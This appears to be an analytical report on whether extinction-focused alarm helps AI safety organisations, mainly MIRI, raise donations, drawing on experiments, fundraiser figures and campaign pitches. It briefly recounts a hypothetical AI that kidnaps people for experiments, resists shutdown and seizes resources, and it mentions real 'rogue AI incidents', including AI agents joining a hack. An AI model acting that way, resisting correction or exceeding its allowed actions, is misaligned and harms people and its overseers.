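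These focus groups can suggest explanations but can't measure an effect. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other passages between rounds. For example, the August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed some skeptics. Participants in July supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so even a warning that convinced them may not have been the reason for their support.

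Campaigners disagree about whether the public has rejected the warning or barely heard it. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public", which ControlAI hopes to close through online video creators. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement. More publicity could find many new supporters if Miotti is right, but it would mostly reach people who don't respond to this message if Trippenbach and colleagues are right.

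Accounts of Seismic's polling conflict on whether public concern about losing control of AI has fallen. The LessWrong post cites a Seismic survey as showing that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on Seismic's 2025 survey, describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent.

### What extinction warnings do to people's opinions

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased algorithms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

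Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. The headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

This is reassuring for an AI safety group that doesn't want to harm other causes, but it applies to concern, not donations. A reader who worries about both extinction and biased algorithms can still give the same $100 to only one charity.

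*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of alarm itself. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, which differed only in emphasis. The first described only the dangers, the second emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

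The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. But readers found it less credible than the more hopeful article, and this partly offset its effect on their estimates of the risk.

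All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the others, at least partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. This fits the theory that warnings of a threat work best when people also believe something effective can be done about it. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk.

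The best tone therefore depended on the goal, and fear did better for the more drastic policy. Johanna advises caution because the experiment tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the differences. The experiment asked people whether they supported a pause, but didn't ask them for money.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

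The best evidence that opinions poorly predict actions comes from experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which either promoted a real petition or, in the control group, discussed something neutral. Participants could then sign the petition under their own names and direct money to the organization behind it.

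The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, participants also gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, the share who directed a 25-pence donation to the organization rose by 6.1 points. The amounts were tiny and the money came from the researchers, so these results are weak evidence about gifts of thousands of dollars.

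Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies added 23.7.

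A strategy that aimed to arouse empathy and moral outrage did not make the top three for signatures. Neither did one that explained how individual actions lead to results, although research on fear appeals suggests this should help. But all eight strategies worked fairly well, and the differences between them were modest.

With only 15 and eight points to compare, the studies can't rule out a moderate correlation between opinions and actions. But they do show that a change in opinion can't be treated as a measure of a change in behavior. This matters because most of the AI experiments measure concern, preferences or intentions rather than behavior.

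Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who did. An alarming appeal might likewise raise money mainly from existing sympathizers.

None of the organizations in these studies works on AI safety. The closest in subject is probably the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, whose petition was about the risk of nuclear war. Other studies of AI messages also don't measure donations. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded signatures on Change.org petitions, but it was about AI's effect on the economy. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, mentions signing petitions and joining campaign groups as possible outcomes,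 but not giving money.

### How the least popular message could raise the most money

The average response to a message can be a poor guide to how much money it will raise, even when it is a good guide to the message's political value. A campaign to influence an election needs many people to care at least a little, because even the most worried person has only one vote. The amount a fundraiser raises depends on the size of the gifts as well as the number of donors. A fundraiser can therefore do well with a few people who care a great deal, because one of them can give as much as dozens of others.

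Suppose an organization sends one appeal about jobs and another about extinction, each to 100,000 similar readers (an invented figure).

| Invented figures | Jobs appeal | Extinction appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who give | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Donors | 500 | 50 |
| Average gift | $40 | $3,000 |
| Income | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Income per reader | $0.20 | $1.50 |

The extinction appeal persuades a tenth as many people as the jobs appeal but raises seven and a half times as much. Its income would be the same even if the other 99,950 readers found it absurd. Seven gifts of $3,000 would raise more than the entire jobs appeal.

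An opinion survey would probably not detect the few readers who would give a lot. If one reader in 2,000 would give $3,000, a survey of 1,063 people, as many as Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, would have a 59 percent chance of including no such person. Even if it included one or two, their answers would barely change the average.

There are reasons to think such donors exist. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to face warnings of death and still act on them. Gifts to MIRI's 2025 appeal averaged about $5,000, which is closer to the second column than the first. But nobody sent MIRI's supporters a milder appeal for comparison, so it's unclear whether alarm caused their generosity.

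The case for alarm depends on how many large gifts it adds, because some large donors might have given anyway. People who already fear extinction and trust the organization may send $3,000 whatever the letter emphasizes. Suppose that 45 of the 50 large donors in the example would have given the same amount in response to the jobs appeal, on top of its 500 small gifts. The jobs appeal would then raise $155,000, which is $5,000 more than the extinction appeal.

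Only an experiment with real donations could measure that number, and it would need a very long mailing list. If two versions of an appeal each went to 100,000 people and each drew about 50 donors, the totals would have to differ by about 20 donors for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the amounts raised would be harder, because a single gift of $100,000 could determine the result.

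## MIRI's appeals to individual donors from 2015 to 2025

Without an experiment on real donations, the next best evidence is a comparison of MIRI's appeals before and after it turned to public alarm. In summer 2015 it asked donors to fund technical research, and in December 2025 it asked them to fund a campaign against superintelligence. The second appeal was far more alarming, and individual donors gave nearly three times as much. But much else had changed too, including the terms of the fundraiser.

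### What MIRI offered donors in 2015

Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, presented MIRI as a research nonprofit that worked on technical obstacles to building beneficial AI that is smarter than people. This work is called alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Even this appeal contained some alarm. Soares warned of bad outcomes if researchers kept making AI more powerful without learning how to align it. In his example, a machine told to find a cure for cancer quickly might decide to kidnap people for experiments and resist attempts to shut it down. If it became much more intelligent than people, it might strip the planet of resources to build more computers. He added that superintelligence might follow so soon after human-level AI that nobody would have time to prepare. But he never mentioned human extinction and gave no odds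 of a catastrophe. He gave only one date, saying that most leading researchers expected AI to start rivaling people sometime this century. He also described the benefits of success, such as faster cures for disease.

The appeal set out what MIRI would do at each funding level. With $250,000, it would add one to three researchers to the five it had or was about to have. With $500,000, it would build a team of ten. With $1.5 million, it would recruit mathematicians from around the world. With $3 million, it would strengthen its basic operations and host conferences, and with $6 million, it would start a second research team with a different approach. Soares also listed what three researchers had produced in the past year, including five conference papers and about ten technical reports, but donors had to take it on trust that more papers would make AI safer.

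Over about five weeks, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. MIRI passed its second target and called the fundraiser its biggest so far. There was no matching grant, because the large donors who would normally have funded one gave directly instead. Their gifts are included in the total, so the average is higher than it would have been with a match.

### The fundraisers of 2017 to 2019

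MIRI kept asking for money for research. It passed the last of its three fundraising targets before the end of December and received the maximum $300,000 from a matching campaign (MIRI 2017). It described its mission as maximizing the humanitarian benefit of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI 2018). The next appeal introduced a group of computer scientists and mathematicians who wanted to learn how to "aim" future AI systems at known goals (MIRI 2019).

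MIRI's message barely changed between its 2018 and 2019 fundraisers, but the amount raised fell by 37 percent. According to *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), 348 donors helped MIRI raise $951,817 in 2018. In 2019 it raised $601,120 from just over 259 donors, well short of its $1 million goal. Both totals include matching funds, which MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirms for 2019. Since income can change this much in a year without a change in tone, differences between fundraisers ten years apart may not be due to tone.

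Matching probably explains part of the fall. In 2018 MIRI took part in several matching campaigns, which together with employers' matching programs supplied about 37 percent of the total. In 2019 it depended heavily on Facebook's annual matching event, in which charities competed for a shared pool of $7 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the pool ran out within 14 seconds of opening at 5 a.m. Pacific time. MIRI's supporters had given $45,915 by then, more than half of what they gave that day.

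After that, MIRI held no fundraiser for six years because a few very large gifts made one unnecessary. Colm Ó Riain announced on MIRI's blog that one long-time supporter would give $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. MIRI planned to ask the public again in 2024, but published a status update instead after finding that its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years.

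MIRI's message had changed by then. In a strategy update earlier in 2024, it wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

### How the December 2025 appeal was built

Near the top of its appeal, MIRI (2025) quoted a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, they present it as certain that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's. MIRI gave no date for this, and wrote only that the leading companies were rushing to build superintelligence and that the next few years might be an especially important window.

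Most of the appeal reports on MIRI's staff, projects and budget. The frightening parts are the book passage, a few phrases such as "suicide race" and a short reminder at the end. The appeal doesn't explain why superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas Soares spent several paragraphs in 2015 on how AI might go wrong. The 2025 appeal therefore has a more extreme conclusion and less argument, perhaps because MIRI expected most readers to know the argument already.

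MIRI wrote that the situation was "not hopeless" because superintelligence didn't exist yet and people could stop anyone from building it. It then reported that its communications team had promoted the book and that some members of Congress had told MIRI the book influenced their thinking. Its governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race, and its chief executive had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI cautioned that it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently and that nobody yet knew how far talks with policymakers would lead to action.

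It was less clear what an additional donation would achieve. MIRI wanted to hire people to follow AI news, manage relationships with allies and measure which messages worked, but it didn't know whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. The plan to measure messages suggests that MIRI had not systematically tested the effect of its own warnings. In 2015 MIRI had offered donors five funding levels with a plan for each, whereas in 2025 it set a main target and a $10 million stretch target. Reaching the stretch target would let it hire and experiment faster.

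The main target of $6 million came from MIRI's policy of holding two years of spending in reserve. MIRI had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million in reserve and expected to have $10 million. Its 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The appeal described an emergency for humanity, but MIRI could have paid for about 15 months of work at that rate even if nobody had donated.

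MIRI sought $4.4 million of the $6 million from individual donors, and SFF's matching grant would cover the other $1.6 million if they gave enough by December 31.

### What the appeal raised

Donors gave $1,802,437, and SFF's full match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57 percent of the goal. The whole shortfall was in individual giving, which reached 41 percent of the $4.4 million MIRI had hoped for. MIRI had based the goal on its budget and not on a forecast of what donors would give, so the shortfall doesn't mean that the alarm failed.

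MIRI called this its most successful fundraiser ever, but the record total includes the match, so individuals may not have given more than ever before. In 2017, for example, high cryptocurrency prices helped MIRI raise more than usual from cryptocurrency holders.

The table separates direct gifts from matching funds where possible and adjusts the averages for inflation. The adjustment uses estimates that, by the end of 2025, US consumer prices had risen about 36 percent since mid-2015, 29 percent since the end of 2018, and 26 percent since the end of 2019.

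| Fundraiser | Total with matching | Direct gifts | Donors | Average per donor | Average in late-2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Late 2018 | $951,817 | About $600,000 | 348 | $1,700 | $2,200 |
| December 2019 | $601,120 | Less than $601,120 | Over 259 | Under $2,400 | Under $3,000 |
| December 2025 | $3,402,437 | $1,802,437 | About 350 | $5,150 | $5,150 |

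The 2018 and 2025 figures for direct gifts are not perfectly comparable, because MIRI counted employer matches as matching funds in 2018 but apparently as direct gifts in 2025.

In 2025 dollars, the 2015 appeal raised about $860,000, so direct gifts slightly more than doubled over the decade. Most of the growth came from larger gifts, as the average donor gave 58 percent more and the number of donors rose by a third.

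MIRI had about 350 donors in 2025, almost the same number as in 2018, when it had 348, even though millions of people had watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares in the meantime. If alarm raises money by turning a large audience into donors, the number should have gone up. It may have risen somewhat more than these figures suggest, because in 2025 MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person.

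The 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave the other 38 percent, about $3,500 each.

### How small the small donors were

An average of $5,150 is large for a "small" donation, and the figure is somewhat of an overestimate. If the single anonymous donor in MIRI's count stands for 50 people, there were about 400 donors and the average was about $4,500.

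The typical donor gave much less than the average. About 300 of the 350 gave less than $5,000. If those 300 averaged $1,000 each (MIRI doesn't report the figure), the other 50 must have averaged about $30,000. A donor who gives tens of thousands of dollars can reasonably be called small, but some of the 50 may have given more than that.

MIRI thanked 18 of these larger donors by name. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, at least six of them have given more than $100,000 over the years and three have given more than $500,000, including matching funds their gifts brought in.

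The Tor Project, a nonprofit that makes software for browsing the web anonymously, ran a more typical small-donor campaign at the end of 2019. Tor Project's *December Fundraising Report* (2020) says the campaign raised $304,045 and brought in 4,757 new donors, so the average donor gave at most $64. MIRI raised about twice as much that winter from roughly an eighteenth as many people.

MIRI's results therefore say little about how the general public responds to alarm, since a few dozen committed people determined most of the total.

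### Complaints about missing detail

Some readers thought MIRI told them too little about its work. One asked why the 2024 update contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and why donors should choose it over other AI risk groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details. They said that much of the year had gone into hiring, training and preparing projects that MIRI would announce later, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

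That appeal was much more detailed, but a reader still asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. An employee replied that MIRI mainly asks for money from donors who are happy to finance a range of unusual experiments, most of which may fail. The employee thought that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

The reader was not satisfied and pointed out that other organizations with unpredictable projects still have to explain their results to funders who care about effectiveness. When asked for examples, the employee described MIRI's early theoretical research and the book as clear successes. The employee considered a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

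This exchange suggests that the appeal was likely to persuade people who trusted MIRI's judgment, since donors need that trust to give $10,000 without knowing which projects it will pay for. Many of MIRI's supporters had probably formed that trust long before they read the appeal, and might have responded to a calmer one too.

### Whether alarm explains the increase

After inflation, individuals gave about $940,000 more in 2025 than in 2015. The more alarming message could have caused some of this increase, but several other causes are plausible.

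The evidence is clearest for the match and the deadline. MIRI received $514,853 before December 25 and $1,287,584 on or after that date, including $582,427 on December 31. So 71 percent of the money came in the last week, and almost a third came on the last day. The appeal was no more alarming on December 31 than at the start of the month, so alarm can't explain why donations were concentrated at the end.

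MIRI's explanation is that many donors rallied to secure the full match. Its first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed. That fits the explanation, since donors giving to secure the match would be expected to slow down once they had done so. The later figure of $1.8 million includes pledges, mailed checks and other gifts that MIRI had not yet processed in January. At least one reader, worried in December that MIRI might lose $1.2 million or more of the grant, publicized the appeal on Twitter and gave about $1,000.

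A match can also be less valuable than it looks if the funder would have given the money anyway. Someone who works part-time for SFF wrote during the fundraiser that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. They guessed that without the request for a match, SFF would have given MIRI less, but not a lot less. Donors therefore had a reason to meet the deadline, but they may have had less influence on SFF's total support for MIRI than "one dollar for each dollar" implies.

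December 31 is also the last day Americans can make a gift that is deductible for that tax year, and many charities receive a rush of donations then. The 2015 fundraiser took place in summer and had no match, so it lacked both incentives. A calm appeal in December 2015 with a $1.6 million match might have raised far more than $632,000. But the timing of the gifts doesn't prove that the match and the tax deadline caused them, because a reader who decided to give out of fear on December 3 could still have waited until December 31 to pay.

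The six years without a fundraiser may have mattered too. Supporters who would otherwise have given every winter may have had more money available and a reason to make up for the missed years. Returning donors gave about $1.1 million, or about $186,000 a year when spread over the six Decembers from 2020 to 2025, well below what MIRI used to raise. But supporters could have donated through MIRI's website at any time, and MIRI had invited gifts in its 2024 update, so it's unclear how much giving they had postponed.

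Returning donors gave about $7,200 each, three times the 2015 average before adjusting for inflation, but the long gap also makes this figure hard to interpret. People who come back after so many years are likely to be the most committed, and the 2025 average leaves out those who gave a little in 2015 and then lost interest. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors in its history, so the 155 who returned are about 3 percent of those who had given before.

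The new donors, who gave about $685,000, seem to be better evidence that alarm attracts donations, since many of them may have discovered MIRI through its warnings. But their gifts would also be partly due to MIRI's new fame, much of which came from the bestselling book. The effects of alarm and fame are hard to separate because the book is itself alarming, and its frightening title may have increased the number of people who heard of MIRI. AI had also become far more capable and familiar since 2015, and people could have begun to worry about it without MIRI's influence.

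Weak cryptocurrency prices might have reduced the amount the appeal raised. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency holders had given it substantial support in boom years and that the market was down for much of the last quarter of 2025. MIRI doesn't estimate the effect, but in 2018, another year of low prices, cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6 percent of the total.

The share of the $940,000 due to alarm cannot be estimated, because there were many causes and few fundraisers to compare. Alarm's effect might be large, zero, or negative, which would mean that a milder appeal with the same match and deadline would have raised more. Apart from cryptocurrency prices, the other changes favor the 2025 appeal, so a simple before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates any benefit of alarm.

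The figures are better evidence against the opposite claim, that a turn to alarm drives existing supporters away. MIRI had given up the research that many of them had originally funded and had adopted a much bleaker message. Returning donors still gave about $1.1 million, more than all 263 donors gave in 2015, even after adjusting for inflation. Some former supporters may well have left because of the change, but those who stayed gave enough to make up for any loss.

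### No new fundraiser by early December 2026

A second appeal with a similar message but no match would help show how much the match mattered. As of December 3, 2026, however, MIRI had not announced a December fundraiser in the latest posts on its updates page. It had little need for one, because the 2025 fundraiser and the two very large gifts that followed had roughly tripled its reserves.

MIRI was still spending money on alarm in November 2026, when it launched *Do Not Accept*, a campaign about extinction with outdoor advertising planned for New York and a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) approved of appealing to emotion but objected that the video never explained why superintelligence would threaten everything people love. The 2025 fundraising appeal had left out the same explanation, but longtime supporters could supply it themselves, unlike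 most people in a cinema.

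## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies as a public appeal

MIRI's fundraisers mostly reach people who already follow its work. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, for a much larger audience. The title is extreme about both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, but it is conditional and gives no date.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they hope to rally decision-makers and ordinary people to take AI seriously. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page on the book's website calls for an international treaty banning superintelligence and invites people to pledge to march for it in Washington. MIRI repeats the invitation on its page for new supporters, and suggests they also press their representatives for an international pause and subscribe to its newsletter. Neither page asks for money.

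*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. A reader who calls a senator but never donates has therefore done what MIRI hoped for, and low donations from readers would not make the book a failure.

The pledge to march also addresses the temptation to leave the work to others. The organizers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, so nobody has to travel to Washington for a protest too small to matter. MIRI tells readers they can be sure "your presence will count", a claim about response efficacy.

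Yudkowsky has not always paired his warnings with a remedy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an ostensibly joking post from April 1, 2022, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. An appeal in that spirit would combine a severe threat with almost no efficacy, whereas the book proposes a treaty and gives readers a way to campaign for it.

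A book that doesn't ask for money can still lead to donations. For that to happen, a person has to hear of the book, believe its warning, contact an organization such as MIRI, and make a first gift. People drop out at every step, so a large audience may produce very few donors.

### Attention

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and *The New Yorker* and Audible both listed it among their best of the year. MIRI reports the rank but no sales figure. A bestseller list compares books with one another over a short period, so the rank doesn't measure how many copies sold.

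A bestseller list also doesn't show who bought the book. In a newsletter, MIRI (2026) thanked its community for helping the book succeed and wrote that it might never have made the list without them. Sales to existing supporters can make a book visible to strangers, but they don't themselves increase the number of people who worry about AI.

The attention spread well beyond that community. Public figures as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed the book. By June 2026 it was on sale in seven languages besides English, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), and a clip of Soares speaking about it at Harvard had gone viral on TikTok.

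MIRI says that some journalists called the book a must-read and others dismissed it. Kraus, writing for the legal and security site Lawfare, thought the argument depended on unsettled questions. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called the title "hyperbolic" and said the book had not been on his reading list.

Williams found the title hard to believe, but he still read and reviewed the book. Other people may have seen the same title and decided not to read it. Only a test of different titles could show whether this one attracted more people than it put off.

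### Belief

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the only measurement of how the book's argument affects an audience. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

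About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching anonymous surveys before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges.

The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median could only move by a whole range. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and six lowered it.

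The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

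Newcomers raised their estimates during the evening, but self-described experts did not. The decline among experts came from only two people, so it may mean nothing. The pattern among the rest is more convincing because the groups began the evening with similar estimates.

If readers react the same way, the book would do little to change the beliefs of MIRI's returning donors, who presumably know its argument well. It could change newcomers' beliefs more, but they also need more persuading before they give, since they may never have heard of MIRI and have no reason yet to trust it with their money.

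The survey is weak evidence of persuasion because its participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their average estimate was already about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. In addition, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Results from such a sympathetic audience can't show how the book affects people who doubt its claims or have no interest in them.

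The study also had no control group. Some participants may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who plainly thought the number should be high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove it. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in a favorable result. Nobody surveyed the participants again later, when some of the effect could have worn off.

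An hour of live discussion also differs from reading a book. Kestin raised objections for Soares to answer on the spot, which might have made the case more or less credible than it is in the book.

Even a lasting change in belief would not necessarily lead to a donation. Kestin and Soares didn't ask participants whether they felt afraid, whether they thought a treaty was achievable, or what they intended to do.

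### From readers to donors

The march page gives a rough idea of how many people act on the appeal. Its counter stood at 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the number needed, and another 1,896 people had signed up for news of the march. Both numbers are tiny compared with the millions of views that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares received. But one person can account for many views, and a pledge to travel to Washington is a lot to ask of someone who has just watched a podcast. Some of those who pledged may not have read the book.

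MIRI has since tried to reach people who don't already fear extinction. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will become more open to its views on long-term risk. This is a sensible response to message tests in which extinction ranked last, but the service is too new to show whether such readers become supporters, let alone donors.

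Readers persuaded by the book may also donate to other organizations. MIRI's page for new supporters recommends six, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. These donations would not appear in MIRI's figures, and the recipients might not know that the book prompted them.

No published figure ties donations to the book. In its review of the December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI counts 195 new donors but doesn't say how they found it or mention the book as a cause. Those donors gave about $685,000, roughly a tenth of what MIRI spent that year. The book could have accounted for all of that money or none of it, and nothing MIRI has published narrows the range.

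The book could also have raised money from people whose beliefs it didn't change. MIRI presented it to donors as the main achievement of its communications work in 2025. A longtime supporter might have given more because they were impressed that MIRI could produce a bestseller and get its president onto national news programs. A successful book with a calmer title might have had the same effect.

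MIRI could easily find out whether the book's readers become donors in meaningful numbers by asking new donors where they first heard of the organization, and by printing a web address in the book that appears nowhere else. Neither method would show whether alarm led them to donate.

Before publication, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they wouldn't "ever see a dime" from the book unless it dramatically exceeded their expectations. In December 2025, MIRI reported, without giving amounts, that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it, and that MIRI did not expect sales to become a source of net income. MIRI wrote that the book's purpose was to raise an alarm and spur the world to action.

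An email costs almost nothing to send, so nearly all the money it raises is gain. Donations prompted by the book would first have to cover the loss on producing and promoting it, and even $685,000 might not have been enough to do that.

### A year later

On the first anniversary of publication, MIRI offered 1,000 free copies of the e-book, which makes sense for a group that values readers more than sales. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) notes that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress that January. Much of its recap of the year concerns real incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack. Most of these had not yet happened when the book was written, so the book had to rely more on argument and prediction.

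The same events make the book's influence harder to trace. By autumn 2026, MIRI was attributing the new global conversation about AI to several developments, including the rogue AI incidents and calls for a slowdown from company heads and over a thousand employees. Someone who first gave to MIRI that autumn could have been reacting to any of these without having read the book.

MIRI made its November 2026 campaign, *Do Not Accept*, with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign is based on the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading, and its website lists five terms that AI companies have supposedly imposed on the public. One reads, "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone," which is slightly less certain than the book's claim.

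Visitors can refuse the terms by entering a name, an email address and a town. MIRI doesn't ask for money on the form, but visitors can agree to receive updates, which lets MIRI contact them again.

The campaign relies on more than fear. It also accuses AI companies of repeatedly breaking their safety commitments. One example on its site is Anthropic's promise to pause development that it couldn't make safe, which the company dropped in 2026. MIRI's chief executive said that the public "never agreed to the risks". Such language invites anger, the emotion linked to action in Social Change Lab's trial, but MIRI has not published a test of the campaign.

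According to rcc, the video never explains the danger, and emotion alone changes no minds because most people already think extinction would be bad. The campaign also never defines superintelligence. Viewers have to visit the website to hear the argument, and rcc doubted many would.

Two other LessWrong users defended the campaign. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. Biddulph thought people often respond better when the emotion comes first and the explanation later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a lack of ads suggests that few people really care. rcc answered that most people judge AI by bad customer service chatbots and find the leap from those to *The Terminator* far-fetched.

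None of them had data on how viewers reacted, but the Engagious focus groups lend rcc some support, since the Hugging Face incident made the danger seem plausible to participants. The campaign's website opens with that incident, describing how about 700 AI agents joined the attack. The video shown in cinemas gives no such concrete example.

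## How organizations address small donors and larger funders

MIRI's fundraiser, book and advertising campaign reached different audiences, but each also promoted something different. Two fundraising pitches by the same group are easier to compare, because the group's work stays much the same while the readers change. PauseAI US, ControlAI and PauseAI have each written pitches for a general audience and for people who want to see plans and budgets. These pitches differ in date, length and the sum requested as well as in audience.

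### PauseAI US

PauseAI US collects gifts from the general public on Every.org. In its short appeal there, it asks people to "raise the alarm" and help slow AI "before it's too late". The only danger it describes is that someone may build superhuman AI before anyone understands how to control it. It argues that public pressure can shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable, and so make strict laws possible. It lists the work that donations support but doesn't say what any of it costs.

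In November 2024 the group needed money quickly and posted a much more detailed pitch on Manifund and the EA Forum. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. PauseAI US (2024) opened with the news that the group had received nothing in SFF's main grant round and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. The urgency in this opening is about the group's finances rather than a threat to humanity.

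It asked for $150,000 to keep going until mid-2025. Salaries would cost $260,000 a year, events up to $15,000 and running costs about $24,000. For the first half of 2025, it promised a protest every quarter, monthly flyering and at least two lobbying events. It also described the backgrounds of its three staff members. The pitch refers to "AI danger" and mentions existential risk once in passing, but never describes a catastrophe.

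PauseAI US makes the same argument for why donations would help in its 2024 pitch and its general profile on Every.org, which repeats a paragraph from the pitch almost word for word. The group argues that it could do good without ever winning a treaty, because demanding a pause makes milder safety laws look more reasonable. The profile also mentions "the risk of human extinction from AI", which makes the threat somewhat more explicit for the general public than it was for forum readers.

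Forum readers give small amounts, but many of them judge a charity much as a foundation's staff would. One asked what PauseAI US added to the lobbying of several other groups, and why anyone should expect its lobbyist, Felix De Simone, to be good at the job. De Simone replied that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices in earlier environmental campaigns. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months.

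Another reader asked what SFF had told the group, since a refusal by one funder might be a reason for others to refuse too. Others asked what would happen if the group raised more or less than its target, and whether its director, Holly Elmore, would give part of her salary to other charities. On Manifund, a donor with a limited budget was choosing between PauseAI US and PauseAI. Elmore replied that PauseAI US had three full-time employees and PauseAI then had none.

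One reader offered Elmore a deal like one they had already made with another supporter, and she wondered what they could bet on. She pointed out that PauseAI had no official estimate of when a catastrophe might come or how likely it was. The case for donating, she wrote, depended on how much a grassroots movement would help, not on "exactly how imminently doom is upon us".

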